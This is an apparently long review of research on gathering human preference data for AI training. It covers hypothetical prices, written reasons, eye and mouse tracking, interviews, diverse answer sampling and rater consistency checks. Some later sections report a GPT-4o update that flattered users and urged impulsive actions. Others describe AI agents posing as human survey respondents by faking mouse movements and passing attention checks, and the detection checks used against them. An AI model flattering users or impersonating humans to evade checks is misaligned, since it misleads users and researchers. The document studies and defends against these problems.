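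Five annotators made more than 25,000 judgments, saying how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one typical case with a high price, the worse answer was only an error code. In one with a low price, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal.

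The most direct test used two imaginary chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which chatbot they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The researchers then used each kind of data to train a real language model with seven billion parameters.

| Test of the trained model | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
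|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, counting each case by its price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automated test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices had about the same overall accuracy, but it was right more often in the cases that mattered. It did worse on style, which is a reasonable trade-off if the prices are right. The second row is a weak test because it scores a model trained on prices by how well it matches prices. Claude, another AI model, classified each difference as substance or style.

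The payments were hypothetical, and people can be generous with money they don't have to spend. Money also matters less to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each annotator's prices by how much those prices vary. This puts rich and poor annotators on the same scale, but it also removes any real difference between someone who cares a great deal about every answer and someone who hardly cares about any. That doesn't affect their aim, which is to estimate a single developer's preferences. Anyone collecting data to estimate average utility across a population would have to decide whether such differences should count.

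The extra time is small enough for a paid platform, but results from five experienced annotators can't show how the general public would handle the question. Its most likely use is to compare one person's judgments with each other and find out which mistakes matter most to that person.

### Written reasons

A price can show that an improvement matters, but not why. A comment that an answer "invented a reference" gives the developer something to fix and helps a second person check whether the complaint is true. PRISM, MultiPref and Community Alignment all include written comments or justifications.

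Learning values from annotators' comments requires annotators to know why they chose as they did, which is doubtful. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, and preferred answers that agreed with them. An annotator influenced by a confident tone could sincerely write "more accurate". The comment would then record what the annotator believed about the answer, but not what caused the choice. A developer who trained a model to satisfy such comments could reward a confident tone.

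Comments are more reliable as evidence of what people noticed. If most people who chose an answer containing a false claim never mention the claim, they probably missed it, so their votes are weak evidence of how much they value accuracy.

Written answers can also expose careless work. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, asked MTurk workers to summarize each chatbot conversation they had just finished. The researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers for weak or non-committal summaries. Those 24 had done 9.4% of the tasks. This check is less useful if workers can have a chatbot write the summary.

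### Eye movements and the mouse

Eye tracking doesn't require people to explain themselves. In the laboratory experiment at Telefónica, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that their 24 participants read the answers they preferred differently from those they rejected. They also compared participants' reading with the weight language models gave to each word, and found that the two matched more closely for the preferred answers.

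Most attempts to train reward models on gaze have not used participants like these. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used software that predicts how long a typical reader would look at each word, based on earlier recordings of people reading ordinary English texts, and added the predictions to a reward model's input. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) extended this approach by spreading each predicted reading time over the neighbouring words, because readers also take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right.

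| Study | New participants | Compared with | Accuracy in predicting choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, 2024 | None | Text alone | 65.5% to 71.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | None | The 2024 method | 69.2% to 74.8% |
| Chang and colleagues, 2026 | 59 | Text alone | 55% to 64% |

The first two rows show the best results with one language model on one dataset, and the gains varied elsewhere. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, Lee and colleagues' method added only about three points. Spreading the reading times equally in both directions worked nearly as well as spreading them unequally (74.2% compared with 74.8%), so most of the gain did not depend on copying the lopsided way people read.

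Neither of these methods records anything about the annotator. The software calculates the gaze from the text, so the gaze is the same for an annotator who chose A as for one who chose B. The calculated gaze can help a reward model pick out the important words in an answer, but it can't show what an individual annotator values or how strongly. Only the gain in the third row is relevant to signal richness.

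Chang and colleagues recorded workers at home through their own webcams. Each worker picked topics and calibrated the eye tracker, then asked a chatbot at least three questions about each topic and rated or compared the answers. The website logged gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. In the comparisons, reward models given only the text did little better than guessing, partly because the answers came from good chatbots and the workers didn't know the topics well. Adding features such as how far and how long each worker read raised accuracy to 64%.

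That figure may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those they then tested the result on. Also, 27 people did 80% of the work in the full collection.

Mouse data was more useful than webcam gaze data. People have to scroll through a long answer, so mouse data shows how far they have got, while gaze helped mainly with short answers. Any website can record mouse movements without calibration or a camera. These recordings could be valuable, since only 1% to 3% of users ever give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, according to one estimate that Chang and colleagues cite.

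Time spent on an answer is ambiguous, because someone may linger on an answer they like or on one that confuses them. People also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, and some barely read the answers at all. Chang and colleagues could interpret the movements only because they also had each person's stated preference. Mouse data therefore seem most useful for extending explicit ratings, or for identifying ratings by people who never reached the end of the answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of mouse movements during preference judgments, warns that such data could also reveal who the participants are, so a collector can't treat the data as anonymous just because they contain no names.

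### Long interviews

An interview takes the most time and produces the most material about each person. In 2024, Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 people for two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as well as they matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. This suggested that one long conversation could replace many separate judgments.

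A more recent test on a harder task was much less encouraging. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions about different parts of their psychology, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants also answered 25 questions about value conflicts, most with three or four options. A language model then tried to predict their answers to these 25 questions.

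| What the predicting model received | Dilemma questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The ten main answers | 39.5% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| A summary of the interview | 38.8% |

Guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both kinds. The interviews did contain information about the participants, since the model identified people's self-reported personality type 54% of the time with the full transcript, up from 33%.

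Su and colleagues had another AI model examine the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. Someone may describe themselves as loyal and honest without hinting at what they would do when a friend asks them to lie. The researchers conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not the rules people use to decide.

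The two studies differ in more than length. Many survey questions ask about attitudes or circumstances that come up naturally in a long conversation about someone's life, while the answer to a dilemma depends on how the person ranks two things they care about. Su and colleagues also didn't repeat the dilemmas later, so it is unclear how consistent the participants were. If people often changed their minds, no interview could have predicted their answers very well. The result still counts against using a general interview to infer preferences that someone never stated.

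The cost of interviewers is becoming less of an obstacle. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) cites an Anthropic project in which an AI interviewed 1,250 professionals about working with AI. *AInterviewer* (2026) compared an AI interviewer with trained human interviewers in a pilot study with university students. The AI-led interviews produced more text in total. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific (3.8 versus 3.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant.

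More text is useful only if it concerns the judgments the collector wants to understand. An interviewer could show someone two answers to a medical question, ask which they prefer, and then change one detail at a time, rather than ask about their life and values in general. If the person stops preferring the friendlier answer once it leaves out a warning, the collector has learned how they weigh friendliness against the warning. A few dozen such interviews could also reveal considerations that nobody had thought to include in a mass rating form.

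## Choosing which answers people compare

A rating form can leave out whole answers as well as considerations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular reply about how healing takes time. Suppose a developer recruits a representative sample of adults and shows them two secular answers. Participants who wanted a faith-based reply will still pick one of the two, and the data won't show that they wanted something else.

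If the answers people compare never include a religious one, the reward model can only estimate a religious answer's score from how closely its wording resembles that of other answers. Recruiting more people, or collecting more detail about each of them, would not help.

The answers people compare usually come from AI models, which write each one independently. If a model gives a religious answer to a given prompt 2% of the time, a set of four answers will include at least one religious answer only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). The preferences people can express therefore depend on what the model tends to write.

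### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues compared what people choose with what models write. Their nationally representative YouGov survey covered 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person got 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60 everyday ones, such as requests for a wedding toast or productivity tips.

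Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, wrote all four answers to each prompt. One was the default, which it wrote when asked only for a short answer. For the others, the researchers asked it for answers that reflected different positions on a value dimension, then picked three by hand. They usually labelled two as opposite poles and the third as balanced. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into the other languages.

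For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study.

| Dimension | Answers scored 0 | Answers scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride | Stress reason, individual autonomy and social change |
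| Survival to self-expression | Stress economic and physical security | Stress individuality, diversity and having a say in decisions |

When someone asked what to have for dinner, for example, the survival answer suggested something quick and filling, and the self-expression answer called dinner a chance to express yourself. Balanced answers scored 0.5, and a person's score on each dimension was the average for the answers they chose. In all five countries, people's scores spread widely around the balanced position. Scores hardly differed between countries, perhaps because the prompts were ordinary, whereas Inglehart and Welzel had built their dimensions on questions about subjects such as God and abortion.

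The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, almost every model came out as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. This figure doesn't measure how often people would choose a model's answer. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, but in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

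### What the scores leave out

The main analysis excluded every choice of the default, the model's ordinary answer. This was reasonable because the default usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression answer, which gave that side two of the four options. But Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The 41% is therefore based only on cases where people chose a different answer. Including the default moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many people in every country still lean towards survival. Scores on the traditional dimension remain balanced.

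People could also prefer the default for reasons unrelated to these values. When the prompt asked how to change a flat tyre, only the default explained how. The survival answer promised a step-by-step guide but contained no steps, and the self-expression answer suggested using the occasion to build a deeper connection with the car.

Excluding the default also left few choices per person. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so a typical American's score on each dimension rested on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three labelled answers would have a 37% chance of scoring below 0.5 over three choices, so even a population of identical people would look varied. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that ratings can vary widely even when annotators have no real preference. The models' scores were averages over all the prompts,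 which made them look more uniform. The contrast between varied people and uniform models is therefore probably exaggerated, and the 41% is best treated as rough. The finding that models lean one way is more secure, because it doesn't depend on any individual's score.

The two dimensions also leave out much of what people care about in an answer, such as humour, tact or the amount of detail. Zhang and colleagues chose two broad, well-known dimensions to show that ordinary data collection can miss even these. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

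### Why more models do not mean more variety

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that taking answers from several models adds less variety than one might expect. They asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. Most were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group described time as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

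Zhang and colleagues found that raising a model's *temperature*, which makes it pick less likely words more often, did not consistently bring in more of the missing values either. A model can still give the same secular advice in different words.

### Asking for different answers together

Their solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single prompt that tells a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes the four in sequence, so it can take the earlier ones into account when it writes the next.

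For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four answers together, one suggested working for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

| Share of four-answer sets with at least one | Independent answers | Answers written together |
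|---|---|---|
| Traditional answer | 15% | 60% |
| Survival answer | 30% | 53% |

These are averages across models for the survey's prompts, and the instruction did not mention either value. With independent sampling, a collector would have to show at least 23 answers at a time, instead of four, to include a traditional answer in 60% of sets. Even with the new method, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

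The researchers also tested whether the wider choice affects what a model learns. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues had recruited an unusually wide range of people, and paired them with three different sets of answers. GPT-4o then acted as an annotator with one fixed value, for example by always choosing the most traditional answer. The researchers trained a small Llama model on these choices and had it answer new prompts. GPT-4o judged whether its answers reflected the value better than the untrained model's did. A result of 50% means training made no difference.

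| Value to learn | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Answers written together by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The table shows results for direct preference optimization. Across four methods and two model sizes, the answers written together did better than PRISM's originals in 31 of 32 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these values from PRISM's answers. That is a little too strong, because training on those answers moved the model some way towards traditional and survival values.

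This test shows that a wider choice of answers can convey a preference that a narrow choice hides. No people took part, so it doesn't show that real annotators would express their preferences as consistently as GPT-4o did. Using GPT-4o both to choose and to grade is less of a problem than it may seem, because the test measured whether the model could learn GPT-4o's preferences, whatever they were.

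### When similar answers crowd the choice

Near-copies can also distort the result, even when every kind of answer is present. Standard training ranks answers by average win rate, so repeating one answer changes the averages of the rest. In an invented example, religious comfort beats secular comfort with 60% of votes and ties with practical advice, while secular comfort beats practical advice with 65%. The collector then adds a near-copy of the practical advice. If it gets the same votes as the original, secular comfort's average rises from 52.5% to about 57%, overtaking religious comfort, whose average falls from 55% to about 53%.

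| Answer | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Religious comfort | 55% | 53.3% |
| Secular comfort | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Practical advice | 42.5% | 45% |

Secular comfort moves into first although nobody has changed their mind, because it now has two chances to beat its weakest rival. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that standard training has this weakness and propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In their experiment with AI models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the rewards much less under the new method. Reweighting can't supply a missing answer, so a collector would still need to vary the answers first.

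### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, which tries to combine detail about each person with a broad range of people. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, the annotator chooses among three answers that Llama generated together and one default answer. In later turns, Llama generates all four together. Keeping the default in the first turn is sensible because it shows whether people prefer the unusual answers to what they would ordinarily get.

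The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a lasting preference from a single odd choice. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Each explanation is about a single comparison, whereas those in PRISM are about a whole conversation. An explanation can show whether someone rejected a religious answer because of the religion or because it was vague. Other researchers have begun to use the data. *MixDPO* (2026), for instance, tests a training method for varied preferences on Community Alignment, PRISM and Anthropic's HH.

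The annotators were still a select group. A data-labelling company hired them and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They all needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked explanations written in English. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. In the United States, 42% of the annotators had at least some graduate education, and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school.

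The researchers had hoped to match education too, but had to settle for a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. This did not balance their politics. In the balanced American subset, 34% called themselves left-leaning and 15% right-leaning, compared with 33% and 17% in the full American sample.

The choice of prompts also limits the dataset. About 69% of the conversations began with a prompt from a prepared list, and the researchers had told the model that wrote the list to avoid mental and emotional health, physical health, politics and human rights. A prompt about bereavement, the researchers' own motivating example, would probably not have made the list. Annotators could raise such subjects themselves, and the instructions encouraged them to discuss topics like religion and politics. But the prepared prompts are the ones that many people answered, so the dataset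 is weakest at showing how people disagree about some of the most divisive subjects.

### Who decides what goes on the list

Negatively correlated sampling relies on a model's interpretation of "diverse values", which may be poor. In the five-country survey, the traditional answer about how mitochondria became part of human cells credited a "divine hand". A devout biologist could easily reject that answer and choose a secular one, and the scoring would count this as a secular preference. For factual questions like this, a collector would do better to vary the tone or amount of detail and keep the facts the same.

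Laboratory studies have the same problem. The participants at Telefónica chose between two answers they were given, and recording their gaze could not show whether they wanted a different one. The problem can be worse in these studies, because one with 45 prompts has fewer chances to include the answer someone wants.

One alternative is to use answers that people wrote. *CommunityBench* (2026) takes its answers from Reddit comments, selecting ones that are relevant to the request but differ from one another in meaning, emotional tone and popularity. This avoids the patterns typical of AI-written answers, but limits the choice to what Reddit users wrote.

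Asking the target population is more direct. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better answer if none of those offered suited them, and they also wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The researchers used the results to decide which value dimensions to study, but someone collecting feedback could also show the best of these answers to a much larger group. Adding a "none of these" button to the mass ratings would then help identify prompts that still lack a suitable answer.

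## Checking whether ratings measure what people value

Even when people see a good range of answers, their ratings may have little to do with what they value. One PRISM participant wrote "Hello" and scored the same polite reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use cases like this in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* to argue that anyone collecting ratings should check whether the ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

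### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to sort responses into four kinds. In the first, people have no real opinion and answer to be cooperative. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost uncorrelated. In the second, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention, which is why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. The third comes from a fault in the instrument, such as a confusing form, and the fourth is a settled preference.

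| Kind of response | Check | What the collector would see |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | Repeat the item later | Ratings change at random |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Reword the item but keep its meaning | Ratings change with the wording |
| Fault of the instrument | Reorder the answers, and include items with an obvious rating | The first answer wins in either order, or an obvious failure scores well |
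| Settled preference | Compare items that involve the same value | The person takes a similar position on each, and passes the other checks |

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. Testing the effects of time and order together saves effort, but if a rating changes, nobody can tell which one caused it. The annotators also rated some pairs of identical answers, and gave them the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but it doesn't show that they had settled views about the harder pairs.

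Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat. Repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty items may not be enough to make someone forget a striking answer, so a gap of several days is safer.

### Why real preferences can fail a repeat check

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people preferred the same answer when asked again three days later. Its 87 participants, recruited through Prolific, compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned to judge some of the same pairs again, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

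The Bradley–Terry model predicts many such reversals even when preferences are real, so these reversals don't necessarily mean that a third of the preferences were not real. In this model, someone with a one-point preference for A chooses it 73.1% of the time, so two independent choices match only 61% of the time (0.731² + 0.269²). They match 91% of the time with a three-point preference and 50% with no preference. Under Ghafouri and colleagues' formal definition, however, someone with a genuine preference responds the same way nearly every time, so many mild preferences would count as no opinion.

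Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to distinguish an annotator who clicks at random from one with strong views, but not from one with mild views. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, as large as the gap between 50% and 61%. Pooling the repeats from all annotators gives a much better estimate of how stable the whole dataset is.

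In response, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 pairs judged "much better" for its reward model. The model's accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies to clear preferences and would probably be lower for close ones.

### Consistent answers to different questions

A more serious problem is that consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. Suppose three annotators rate how "helpful" answers are. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third practical enough to act on. Each could pass every check by giving the same ratings a week later, giving the same ratings when the wording or order changes, and taking the same position on every related item. The average of their ratings would still mix three different qualities.

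Survey researchers test whether a question means the same thing to different groups by checking for *differential item functioning*. They take people from two groups who score alike on related items and see whether they still differ on one of them. If annotators who agree about accuracy, warmth and clarity split over which answer is "helpful", the word may mean different things to them. Researchers collecting ratings can also interview a few annotators about how they understood the question, or replace "helpful" with separate questions about each quality.

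Ghafouri and colleagues treat such disagreement as a fault to fix, unlike a difference in values, which a developer might handle by personalizing the model. But the two can overlap, since a person may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they want support from a chatbot. Asking separately about warmth and accuracy would make the ratings easier to interpret, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

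### What the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings show

Ghafouri and colleagues tested for inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people on Prolific rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. An AI model had written 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers mostly selected borderline versions.

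Neither dataset includes planned repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 36% |

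The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 pairs also had identical answers. The rest were mostly cases where someone rated different answers differently, which is the purpose of feedback. An appendix gives a very different count for PRISM, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) inconsistent. About 1,400 participants held up to six conversations each and saw up to four answers to an opening prompt. Pairing those answers would produce up to about 50,000 pairs, so the larger count may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt.

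In 44 cases the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these showed no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, four a fault of the instrument, and one a real but unsettled view. In one case, the answer merely repeated the question, and a participant gave it 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another. In another case, a participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

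All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, fell into the "no real opinion" group. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the content to decide whether a real preference was plausible, so the pattern partly follows from how they sorted the cases. Some of the cases may also not be repeats over time. In one, the participant thanked the model for "very helpful advice", and both copies of the reply mentioned investing. The participant seems more likely to have seen the same reply twice on one screen than to have had the whole exchange twice. Someone asked to rate two identical answers side by side may assume they are supposed to differ.

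The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher judged that the two prompts meant the same thing in three pairs and differed in how harmful they were in the other four. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were people rating the worse prompt as clearly more harmful, as the researcher thought they should. For example, 47 people rated a request for pupils' personal details as more harmful than a question about how a school records grades.

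The three equivalent pairs are a better test. People rated the two items in a pair more than 30 points apart in 47 of 281 cases (17%). One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Differences this large occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 5% for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives.

Even these paired prompts may not be equivalent. One of two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app included the words "without exploiting them", and the researcher judged that this made no difference. Yet in a pair about self-injury, the words "to avoid them" were a reason to expect a lower harm rating. The pairs are good evidence that wording strongly affects some people's harm ratings, but seven pairs are too few to show how common this is.

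### What happens when a collector removes inconsistent raters

People who collect ratings often remove inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how this would affect PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The half of raters with less relative variation rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

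This measure doesn't use repeated items, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that someone is unreliable. Suppose four prompts about self-harm range from a request for help to a request for methods. A person who rates them 20, 40, 60 and 80 is distinguishing between them carefully. Another person reacts only to the topic and rates all four 90. If their ratings vary equally on the other topics, the second person will look more consistent and stricter.

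Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, who called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 is about that share of the 150 prompts. If so, filtering alone would flip 17 verdicts, or 11%. Even 11% is high for ordinary use, because so many of the prompts were borderline. Using a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, but the simulation did not test this for comparison.

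Filtering out inconsistent raters can therefore replace measurement bias with selection bias. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average harm rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the more and less consistent halves. If the people removed were careless, the new average might be more accurate. If they sincerely thought that context mattered, the collector would have mistaken the removal of lenient people for quality control. Traits such as age and politics barely predicted inconsistency, so the filtered sample could keep much the same demographic balance while losing part of the range of opinion.

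Removing people because they disagree with others is even riskier. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators compared AI answers, and the researchers dropped one whose agreement with the rest was 0.49, while the other five agreed with one another at 0.56. The dropped annotator may have been careless or may have had different taste.

It is safer to exclude raters only for mistakes that no opinion could explain, such as rating two identical answers as very different. A collector who wants to go further can train one reward model with the inconsistent raters' data and another without it. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train any models, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

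### What quick approval rewards

Ratings that reward flattery can also pass a consistency check, because someone who enjoys flattery today will probably enjoy it tomorrow. The same goes for length and a confident tone. A reader can see at once that an answer is long, confident and agreeable, but checking whether it is right takes work. This may help explain why length was linked to ratings in PRISM.

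OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a developer being misled by quick approval. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

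According to OpenAI's fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by one point on the main signal, but the flattering answer wins by three points on thumbs-up data. If the thumbs-up data make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6). At 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 (0.9 − 0.7). The change in weight reverses which answer training favors, even though users' opinions are the same.

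Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good, and so did an experiment in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later described the decision as the wrong call.

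In this case, a few people who spent a long time with the model noticed something that didn't show up in a larger number of quick reactions. But their warning was vague, and one success doesn't show that expert impressions are usually right. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of thumbs-up data from the effects of the other changes, saying only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The company has since committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when user tests are favourable.

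Later evidence suggests that people don't reward every attempt to please them. OpenAI had noted that memory, which lets a model use personal details from earlier conversations, sometimes made the flattery worse. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that used such details with answers that did not. When the researchers told the model to personalize as much as possible, participants preferred the answer without personal details 49% of the time and the personalized one 35%. AI judges chose the personalized answers much more often than the participants did. But personalization is not the same as flattery, and these participants saw two answers, unlike someone who clicks a thumbs-up after reading only one.

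A collector can measure how much flattery raises ratings by writing a plain and a flattering version of the same advice, showing each person one at random, and comparing the ratings. The same method works for length or tone, as long as the substance stays the same. To find out whether people would stand by their approval, the collector has to ask them again after they have checked the facts or followed the advice.

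### Responses completed by AI

All of these checks assume that a person gave the rating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI. One suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to count, so 44% is not the share of answers that came from AI. Some of the other 56 may have missed it, and the most experienced researchers reported it more often. Most of the 44 relied on writing style or unusually fast completion, neither of which is proof. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

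How often participants use AI to answer surveys seems to depend heavily on the platform. In surveys of 250 people in total, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on MTurk. Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use, but did not necessarily improve the answers. None of the participants had handed the whole survey to an AI agent.

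Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys while imitating a human respondent. Westwood gave it an invented age, income and education, and a memory of its earlier answers. It simulated reading time and mouse movements, and typed with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Such an agent could also use its memory to answer repeated items very consistently.

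Westwood's test shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that the danger to surveys is overstated, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found no infiltration yet. Both research groups include employees of Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, but their conclusion fits what Xu and Malkin found. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports on an investigation that traced some suspected bots to workers in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

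Low use of agents in the past is weak reassurance now that they have become so cheap. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. The human participants earned £0.75 each, while three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity.

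Three checks together would have caught every agent, though no single check did. Google's reCAPTCHA, which estimates whether a visitor is human, flagged two agents on every run. Logging paste attempts exposed two more, and a hidden instruction to insert certain words exposed the other five. The last two checks need a text box, so they wouldn't work on a form with only rating buttons. Response times were less useful because those of the agents running locally were fairly close to people's.

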